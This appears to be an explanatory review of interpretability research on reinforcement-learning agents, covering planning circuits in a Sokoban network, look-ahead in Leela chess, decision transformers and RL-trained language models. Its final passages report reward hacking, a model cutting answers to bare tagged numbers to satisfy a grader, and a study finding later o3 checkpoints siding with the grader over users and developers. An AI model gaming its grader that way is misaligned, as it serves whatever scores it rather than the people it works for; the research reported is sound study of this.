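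5. The box could equally go right twice and then down twice, so "right" also becomes active on A. Each channel strengthens itself and suppresses the others on the same square, so a small lead grows until one direction remains. In the team's example of such a tie, "down" won because it reinforces itself more strongly.
6. An "agent down" channel copies the box's path one square higher, where the agent must stand to push. Other channels pick out the direction on the agent's current square and pass it to the output.

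After each push, the box's new position on the board cancels the part of the plan that the agent has just carried out.

The network prunes dead ends with the same kernels. When a path hits a wall, the activation there becomes negative, and the kernels carry the negative value back along the path until another branch can take over. In one large level, the team forced the negative values at a wall to be positive, and the plan went through the wall. Across transitions from 512 levels, the same edit prevented pruning in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves, but in only 48.9% for channels that hold the next ten or so moves. The team attributes the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, including the competition in step 5.

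To check the labels, the researchers erased what chosen channels had stored from the previous step, while letting them respond to the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing more channels should do more damage anyway, so they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Edits using the probes from 2024 had worked 82.5% and 20.7% of the time. Edits to the channels just before the output worked 99.7% of the time, which confirms those channels' labels but reveals little about planning.

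An explanation at the level of weights should also predict how the network fails. The DRC trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on larger ones its paths fade after 10 to 15 squares. The team reasoned that stronger kernels would sustain longer paths, so they scaled up the recurrent weights, and the network then solved a 40 × 40 level. The scaling factor is 1.4 in the main text, but in an appendix it is 1.2 and the plan becomes chaotic at 1.4, so the range of workable factors is narrow. The team also found path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions in four more networks trained from different random seeds.

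The account is still incomplete. Twenty-one channels have no label, and the team can't explain why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan needlessly. They also can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, which is a serious gap because much of Sokoban's difficulty lies in the order of the pushes. The known mechanism explains how the network finds a route for one box much better than how it combines the routes for four.

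#### Is it planning?

Although each kernel is a very simple rule, applying the kernels repeatedly produces routes through layouts the network has never seen. The kernels also encode where a push will put a box, which is a partial model of the game's dynamics. A network that had only memorized good-looking moves wouldn't need such a model. This is much stronger evidence than Guez's that the DRC has more than a collection of separate heuristics.

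It is less clear whether the network evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short, it chose the shorter. The network therefore normally prefers short routes because they connect first, and the path activations don't record length or cost. The network does represent rival paths at the same time and select one, which goes beyond what the team had found in 2024, but the one it selects isn't the path with the best predicted reward.

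The 2025 paper nevertheless compares the path activations to a value function and presents the DRC as an example of inner optimization, a possibility Nanda hoped such work would test. The DRC qualifies if pruning blocked routes and favouring strong ones counts as evaluation, but it remains a borderline case under the stricter 2024 definition of search.

### When the planning circuit appears

Both Sokoban groups also worked on problem 8.20 by studying their agents during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps, and trained new probes on each copy. The plan representations mostly appeared early in that period. Copies with clearer plans also gained more from waiting.

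Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the weights behind the competition between directions. Let s be the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and c the average weight to the channels of other directions. Their measure is

(s − c) / (|s| + |c|)

The measure reached its maximum of 1 after 19 million of 2 billion training steps, which they describe as the full structure emerging. But it equals 1 whenever s is positive and c is negative, however small they are. With s = 0.01 and c = −0.01, it is 0.02/0.02 = 1, the same as for the finished network, where the weights are about 0.5 and −0.2. By 19 million steps the signs had settled, but the weights were still growing. The benefit from waiting took longer to develop, and most of it appeared within 70 million steps in the 2024 study.

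These measurements show when the circuit formed but not why training produced it. They also don't cover the interaction between the policy and value outputs, which is the part of problem 8.20 that interests Nanda most.

### Human concepts in chess networks

Problems 8.1 to 8.4 start from *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) by Tom McGrath and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik. According to Nanda's summary, they used linear probes and found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which had learned without any knowledge of human play. They also probed at different stages of training, found that many of the concepts arose suddenly, and compared the order in which the concepts appeared with the history of human chess.

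A probe can only find concepts that the researcher thought to look for. For a replication on Leela Chess Zero, Nanda suggests starting with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which needs no list of concepts. Put the activations in a table X, with a row for each square of each position and a column for each channel. NMF approximates it as

X ≈ WH

where H holds a small number of activation patterns, W says how much of each pattern every square contains, and neither has negative entries. Suppose two squares have activations (2, 4, 0) and (1, 2, 3), and the patterns are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first square is then 2 of the first pattern, and the second is 1 of the first plus 3 of the other. Since nothing can cancel out, each pattern tends to look like a separate part. The researcher can draw its amounts on a chessboard and try to work out what it responds to, perhaps squares that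 the opponent attacks. That interpretation is still a guess until an experiment tests it.

*Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023), by Patrik Hammersborg and Inga Strümke, applies explanation methods to large open-source chess models, which is close to problem 8.1. Bush and colleagues list it among studies of the concepts that game-playing agents learn. Hammersborg and Strümke's earlier work on detecting concepts in an adaptable chess environment is similar in spirit to problem 8.3, which is about small AlphaZero models. Neither work deals with Go, the subject of problem 8.2.

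### Look-ahead in Leela

A network could represent "king safety" whether or not it looks ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network with its external search switched off, so any look-ahead had to happen within a single pass through the network. This version of the network is a transformer, which uses components called attention heads to pass information between input positions. Here, each input position is one square of the board.

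Unlike the DRC, this Leela network learned by imitating the results of search by an earlier model. It is close to the hypothetical case that Guez's team raised of a network trained to copy a planner, so it can't show that reward alone produces look-ahead.

Jenner's team used puzzles with one winning line. They kept only the puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not, about 22,500 out of 900,000, to make simple heuristics less likely to suffice. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

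To test this, the team replaced Leela's activations, one square at a time, with those from a slightly altered board. They chose alterations that changed Leela's move but barely affected the weaker network. They measured the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)). In layer 10, replacing the activations on the landing square of the third move, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, replacing the activations on the most influential other square lowered them by 0.55.

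They then found that one attention head in layer 12 often carries the information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Cutting that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than cutting the head's 4,095 other connections together. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. When they stopped the relevant ones from carrying information away from the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

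Memorized tactical patterns could explain the probe's results, since a typical sacrifice comes with a typical follow-up. They explain the piece-specific heads less easily, because cutting those heads should matter mainly if Leela uses what the piece could do after it arrives. But the puzzles are unusual in that the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, typically because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the rest. The team also followed only one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela does consider alternatives and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though the extent of this look-ahead depends heavily on the position.

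Leela uses both look-ahead and learned heuristics, and the heuristics sometimes override the look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied Leela's output layers to its intermediate activations to see which move it would have played at each stage. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Jenner's measurements gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was working. Late layers had shifted towards safer play, and in 68.3% of cases the final choice was a quiet move. Steering the network away from safety recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

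None of this solves problem 8.4, which is to explain how the network computes a feature. Jenner's team showed where Leela represents a future move and part of how that representation affects the choice of the current move, but not how the network computes the future move. In the DRC, researchers can trace a path from the pixels of a box and a target, through particular kernels, to a push. Nobody has traced a chess move through Leela in that way, and its design makes this harder. An extra component uses the whole board to help set the strength of every connection between squares, and Jenner's team did not examine it.

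## Decision transformers and language models trained with reinforcement learning

Nanda guessed that small transformers might be the easiest RL systems to reverse engineer, which he calls a "fuzzy intuition" in *200 COP in MI*. Transformers seem to him to represent discrete, logical structure more naturally than convolutional networks do, and their attention makes it easier to see where information goes. Discrete inputs should also help, because a researcher can swap a key for a ball and change nothing else. In Problem 8.8, he proposes testing this idea on decision transformers.

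A decision transformer reads recorded play as a repeating sequence of three items: the reward still wanted, the state and the action. During training, the reward still wanted at step t is whatever the recorded player went on to earn by the last step, T:

Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

Take an episode of three steps with rewards of 0, 2 and 1:

| Step | Reward received | Reward still wanted |
|---|---|---|
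| 1 | 0 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The network learns to predict each action from the items before it. After training, the user chooses the first number, and the program subtracts each reward from it as it arrives. The network should play as in the example if the user chooses 3, and like someone who earned nothing if the user chooses 0. One network can therefore imitate both good and bad players, and its training never rewards it for winning.

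### Bloom's gridworld models

Joseph Bloom says Nanda's endorsement of an early description was a significant reason he started *Decision Transformer Interpretability*. In his first task, an agent crosses a small grid to a goal square while obstacles move randomly. The agent gets up to 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for hitting a wall or obstacle. Bloom recorded a PPO agent during its training and trained a decision transformer on the recordings. The transformer has one layer with two attention heads, and its only inputs are the current state and the target for the remaining reward.

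The model's behaviour changes with the reward requested. At 0.9 it heads for the goal, at 0 it stays alive but keeps away from the goal, and at −1 it stops avoiding obstacles. To find which components produce these behaviours, Bloom replaced the output of one component at a time with its average. When he replaced head 1's output, the model walked into obstacles even at 0.9. When he replaced head 0's, it entered the goal from above at −1. When the model approached from the left, replacing the feed-forward layer's output made it enter the goal instead, so no single component is responsible for avoiding the goal.

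Bloom then traced how head 1 avoids obstacles. The input for the remaining target reward pushes the model towards "forward" and away from "right". When the square ahead is empty, head 1 attends to that input and passes on this effect. When an object is in the way, the head attends to the state instead, and objects with high code numbers lower the score for "forward".

The code numbers matter because Bloom fed them in as plain quantities. An obstacle is object 6 and the goal is object 8, so to the network an obstacle looks like three quarters of a goal. Apart from the heads, the square ahead contributes roughly

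0.27 × object number − 0.742 × colour number

to the score for "forward" minus the score for "right". A wall is object 2 with colour 5, which gives −3.17. The goal has colour 1, which gives +1.42, and an obstacle has colour 2, which gives only +0.14. This direct path is therefore a strong wall detector that hardly registers obstacles, and head 1 has to deal with those. Bloom later said that a better encoding gave mostly similar results.

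He calls the analysis a proof of concept. He removed some standard components so that contributions to the scores would add up neatly, and tuned the training to make the model interpretable. Still, the analysis is a fairly direct answer to problem 8.8 for a one-layer network.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* introduced Bloom's next model, MemoryDT, in May 2023. It has three layers and a memory of nine steps. The agent starts beside a key or a ball, walks down a corridor, and has to turn towards the matching object at the end. When Bloom asks for a reward of 0, the model goes to the wrong object. In one of the four possible layouts, it sometimes turns round at the end of the corridor, looks at the first object again, and then chooses correctly. Activation patching showed that information about the first object moves directly from the observation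 where it is visible to the one where the agent chooses, but Bloom had not found a full circuit.

MemoryDT has a learned vector for each object at each position in its view, such as "key at (2,6)". In October 2023, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the vectors for positions where the first object can appear. The main direction separated keys from balls regardless of position. If the network uses this direction to identify the instruction, adding balls in two other positions should cancel the effect of a real key, although no such view occurs in training.

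Together, the two decoys mostly reproduced the effect of a real swap of key and ball. On a scale where 0 is the model's original preference and 1 is its preference after a real swap, they usually scored between 0.8 and 0.9. Single decoys had inconsistent effects, and in one layout the first produced 0.43 of the joint effect while the other produced 0.03. Editing the direction itself changed the model's preferences in much the same way as the decoys, which also shifted the preferences of a second model trained on the same recordings.

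A prediction drawn from a network's internals that holds on unusual inputs is good evidence, and similar to what Nanda hoped for with CoinRun. But the feature concerns what the agent has seen. The study did not explain which circuits combine it with the layout of the targets, or how the remaining requested reward reverses the agent's choice. The second question is the one specific to decision transformers.

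Some evidence also suggests that sequence models keep track of their surroundings. *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (2023) trained a navigation model on only the starting layout, a written instruction and the actions taken. Probes could reconstruct later layouts reasonably well from the model's activations, so it had information about changes it never observed. However, it may not use this information to choose its next action.

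### Transformers that learn within their context

In algorithm distillation, the recordings show agents getting better. Laskin and colleagues ran an RL algorithm on many related tasks and saved each agent's whole history, from its first clumsy episodes to its last. They then trained a transformer to minimize

−Σ log P(aₜ | earlier observations, actions and rewards, and the current observation)

The transformer receives no target reward. To predict an action well, it has to infer how good the agent was in earlier episodes and how much the agent has improved since. On a new task, the transformer's performance improves as its context fills with its own attempts, even though its weights stay fixed.

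One test was Dark Room, where the agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal in a 9 × 9 room and observes only its own coordinates. The transformer needed a context spanning two to four episodes to learn nearly optimally. A version trained only on expert play failed to explore.

Problem 8.9 is to train such a model and interpret it. Nanda bets that fewer than the paper's four layers would be enough, and he points readers to Sam Marks's arguments that people could misread the result. Marks's main objection is that the Dark Room tasks differ only in which of 81 squares holds the goal, so a transformer could do well by returning to the place where an earlier episode earned a reward, or wandering if none did. The expert-trained version failed, but that isn't evidence against this explanation, because experts always succeed and their recordings don't show what to do when no reward comes.

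Two of Laskin's other experiments make memorized answers unlikely. In one, a key and door are invisible and there are 6,561 combinations of their positions. The transformer trained on fewer than 2,000 of these and still played nearly optimally on combinations that were mostly new to it. In the other, it chose among ten slot machines. Rewards favoured odd-numbered machines 95% of the time in training and even-numbered ones 95% of the time in testing, and the transformer adapted almost as well as the algorithm it had learned from. However, a rule of repeating whatever was rewarded could explain much of both results. Marks said he would be persuaded by a transformer that trained on Dark Room and then learned a different kind of task, such as unlocking boxes with keys. Examining the network's internals could also help, by showing whether it only retrieves the location of the last reward or keeps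 estimates of each action's value.

Later, *In-Context Decision-Making from Supervised Pretraining* (Lee et al., 2023) studied a related model and showed that, in theory, it can perform posterior sampling. An agent using this method picks a hypothesis about the task with probability proportional to how well it fits the evidence, acts as if it were true, and then updates. The result describes how an ideal version of the model behaves and doesn't identify any circuit.

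Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama 3 70B, a general language model, as it worked on three tasks. In temporal difference learning, an agent corrects its value estimate by the error

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

If an agent expected 5 points, receives 1 and now expects 6 more, then with γ = 1 the error is +2, so it should raise its earlier estimate. Finding temporal difference learning in a language model makes it more plausible that transformers can do more than return to the last reward, but we can't infer from it what Laskin's much smaller networks do.

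### Copying an agent to clean it up

Problem 8.19 also trains one network to imitate another, but the aim is to get a network without the "vestigial organs" that Nanda suspects RL leaves behind. The copy learns to match the agent's raw action scores, and Nanda suggests also making it smaller than the original.

MemoryDT comes close to this set-up, since it was trained on episodes played by a PPO agent with a recurrent network. Bloom wanted to compare the two but left that for later. The comparison would have been an imperfect test, because MemoryDT learned from sampled actions, two thirds of the episodes came from a deliberately erratic version of the agent, and MemoryDT took a target reward as input, which the PPO agent never had.

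Even so, MemoryDT suggests a limit to Nanda's idea. PPO training often includes a small bonus for unpredictable behaviour, and Bloom's original agent had learned to collect it by taking pointless actions that barely reduced its reward. Those actions entered the recordings, and when Bloom asked for a reward of 0, MemoryDT gave them some probability too. A copy will reproduce any leftover from training that affects the agent's outputs, so only circuits with no visible effect should disappear.

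The Sokoban network would be a good place to try the proposal. Its 21 unlabelled channels may be vestigial, or they may do something researchers haven't understood. If a copy without any counterpart to these channels played equally well, they would seem more likely to be vestigial.

### From RLHF to reasoning models

RLHF adds a second network to interpret, the reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer. The formula is the one Brown and Young used for their maze agents' choices. With scores of 2 and 1, people should prefer the first answer about 73% of the time. An algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the language model may learn to ramble.

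That is a reason to study the reward model itself, which is problem 8.12. Nanda thought typing in text and watching the scores would be a reasonable start. Problem 8.10 is to find how an RLHF model differs internally from an ordinary one, and 8.11 is to look for circuits that plan ahead. Problem 8.13 is to train a model of one or two layers, using a larger language model instead of human judges to save money. Nanda warned that the training alone could be "a massive slog".

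The forum post *Exploratory Analysis of RLHF Transformers with TransformerLens* was an early response. TransformerLens is a software library for recording and editing a transformer's activations, and Bloom used it for his gridworld models too.

By early 2025 Nanda's interests had moved on, and the list of topics he gave to people applying to work with him began with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's r1, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. He pictured them as exploring a tree of possible steps, with reflexes for noticing mistakes and backtracking, and he wanted evidence for or against this. This is a version of the planning question in 8.11, except that much of the plan may now be in the text, so he also asked whether the written reasoning reflects the computation that produces the answer. Another topic was "model diffing", which compares a model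 before and after further training. Nanda thought that goal-seeking and planning could arise during that training, so this is problem 8.10 on a larger scale.

Nanda, by then head of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had gone from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He no longer expected anyone to understand a model fully enough to guarantee that it isn't deceptive. He had more hope for partial tools, including probes that need little compute and detect harmful requests. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) share some of that caution and consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures.

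### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Behavioural studies have produced conflicting evidence on whether RL gives language models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) investigated this question by studying the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that they trained on mathematics problems. The reward came from an automatic check rather than a model of human preferences, and the check accepted an answer only if the number was right and appeared inside a special tag or box.

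Comparing copies from different stages of training is awkward, because a separate sparse autoencoder for each copy would number its features differently. Du's team pooled activations from 13 copies, covering steps 0 to 600, and trained a single autoencoder with 12,288 features on all of them. Feature f then means the same direction in every copy, and its drift is

Δ_f = average activation at the end − average activation at the start

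Roughly ten features accounted for most of the change. Drift was greatest near the output, reaching a maximum of 0.060 at layer 27, compared with 0.013 at layer 6. The features that grew mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. The features that shrank responded more to the things and units in the problem and to connecting phrases.

To test whether the growing features mattered, the team added their directions to the activations of the model from before RL:

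| Model | Right and in the required format | Right in any format | Uses the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before RL, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Most of the apparent improvement is in the last column. The trained model got 30.8% of answers right and used the format 53.3% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 16.4%, close to its score of 17.5%. The difference between steering and RL was within the margin of error. According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the gain, which doesn't match these figures.

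Training for 2,000 more steps did improve the mathematics, raising the share of right answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. The team also found a group of features that arithmetic depends on. Removing them from an RL-trained model cut its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features changed it by less than a point. But forcing the arithmetic features on in the model without RL training recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points that RL had added in that experiment. These features fade during an answer without RL training but stay active throughout with it, so RL may have changed how the network sustains a computation, which adding a single vector can't reproduce.

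Even these gains may draw on abilities the model had before RL. The team took 29 problems that a related model failed before RL and solved afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the pre-RL version reached the right answer to all 29. This supports the view that RL makes good solutions more likely, although a right answer after many attempts doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

Du and colleagues have weaker evidence on whether RL creates new features. Their autoencoder leaves more than half the variance in activations unexplained, so it could easily miss a new feature. They describe a synthetic benchmark for detecting new features but give no results from it. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the features that grew were again mostly about formatting, but tests of whether they caused the improvement were inconclusive.

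In one of their runs, the model's answers to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 9, because the grader gave full reward for a bare answer in the right tag. The model still wrote out normal solutions to new problems.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for a more general tendency of this kind. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader, which is good behavioural evidence that RL can teach a model to please whatever scores it.

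The experiment does not show what changed inside o3. The later versions might represent what the grader rewards and act on that in any task, or they might have many separate habits that happen to match it. A single autoencoder trained on all the versions could show whether a feature for what the grader rewards grows stronger during the run. Adding that feature to an early version would then test whether it is enough to make the model favor what the grader rewards.
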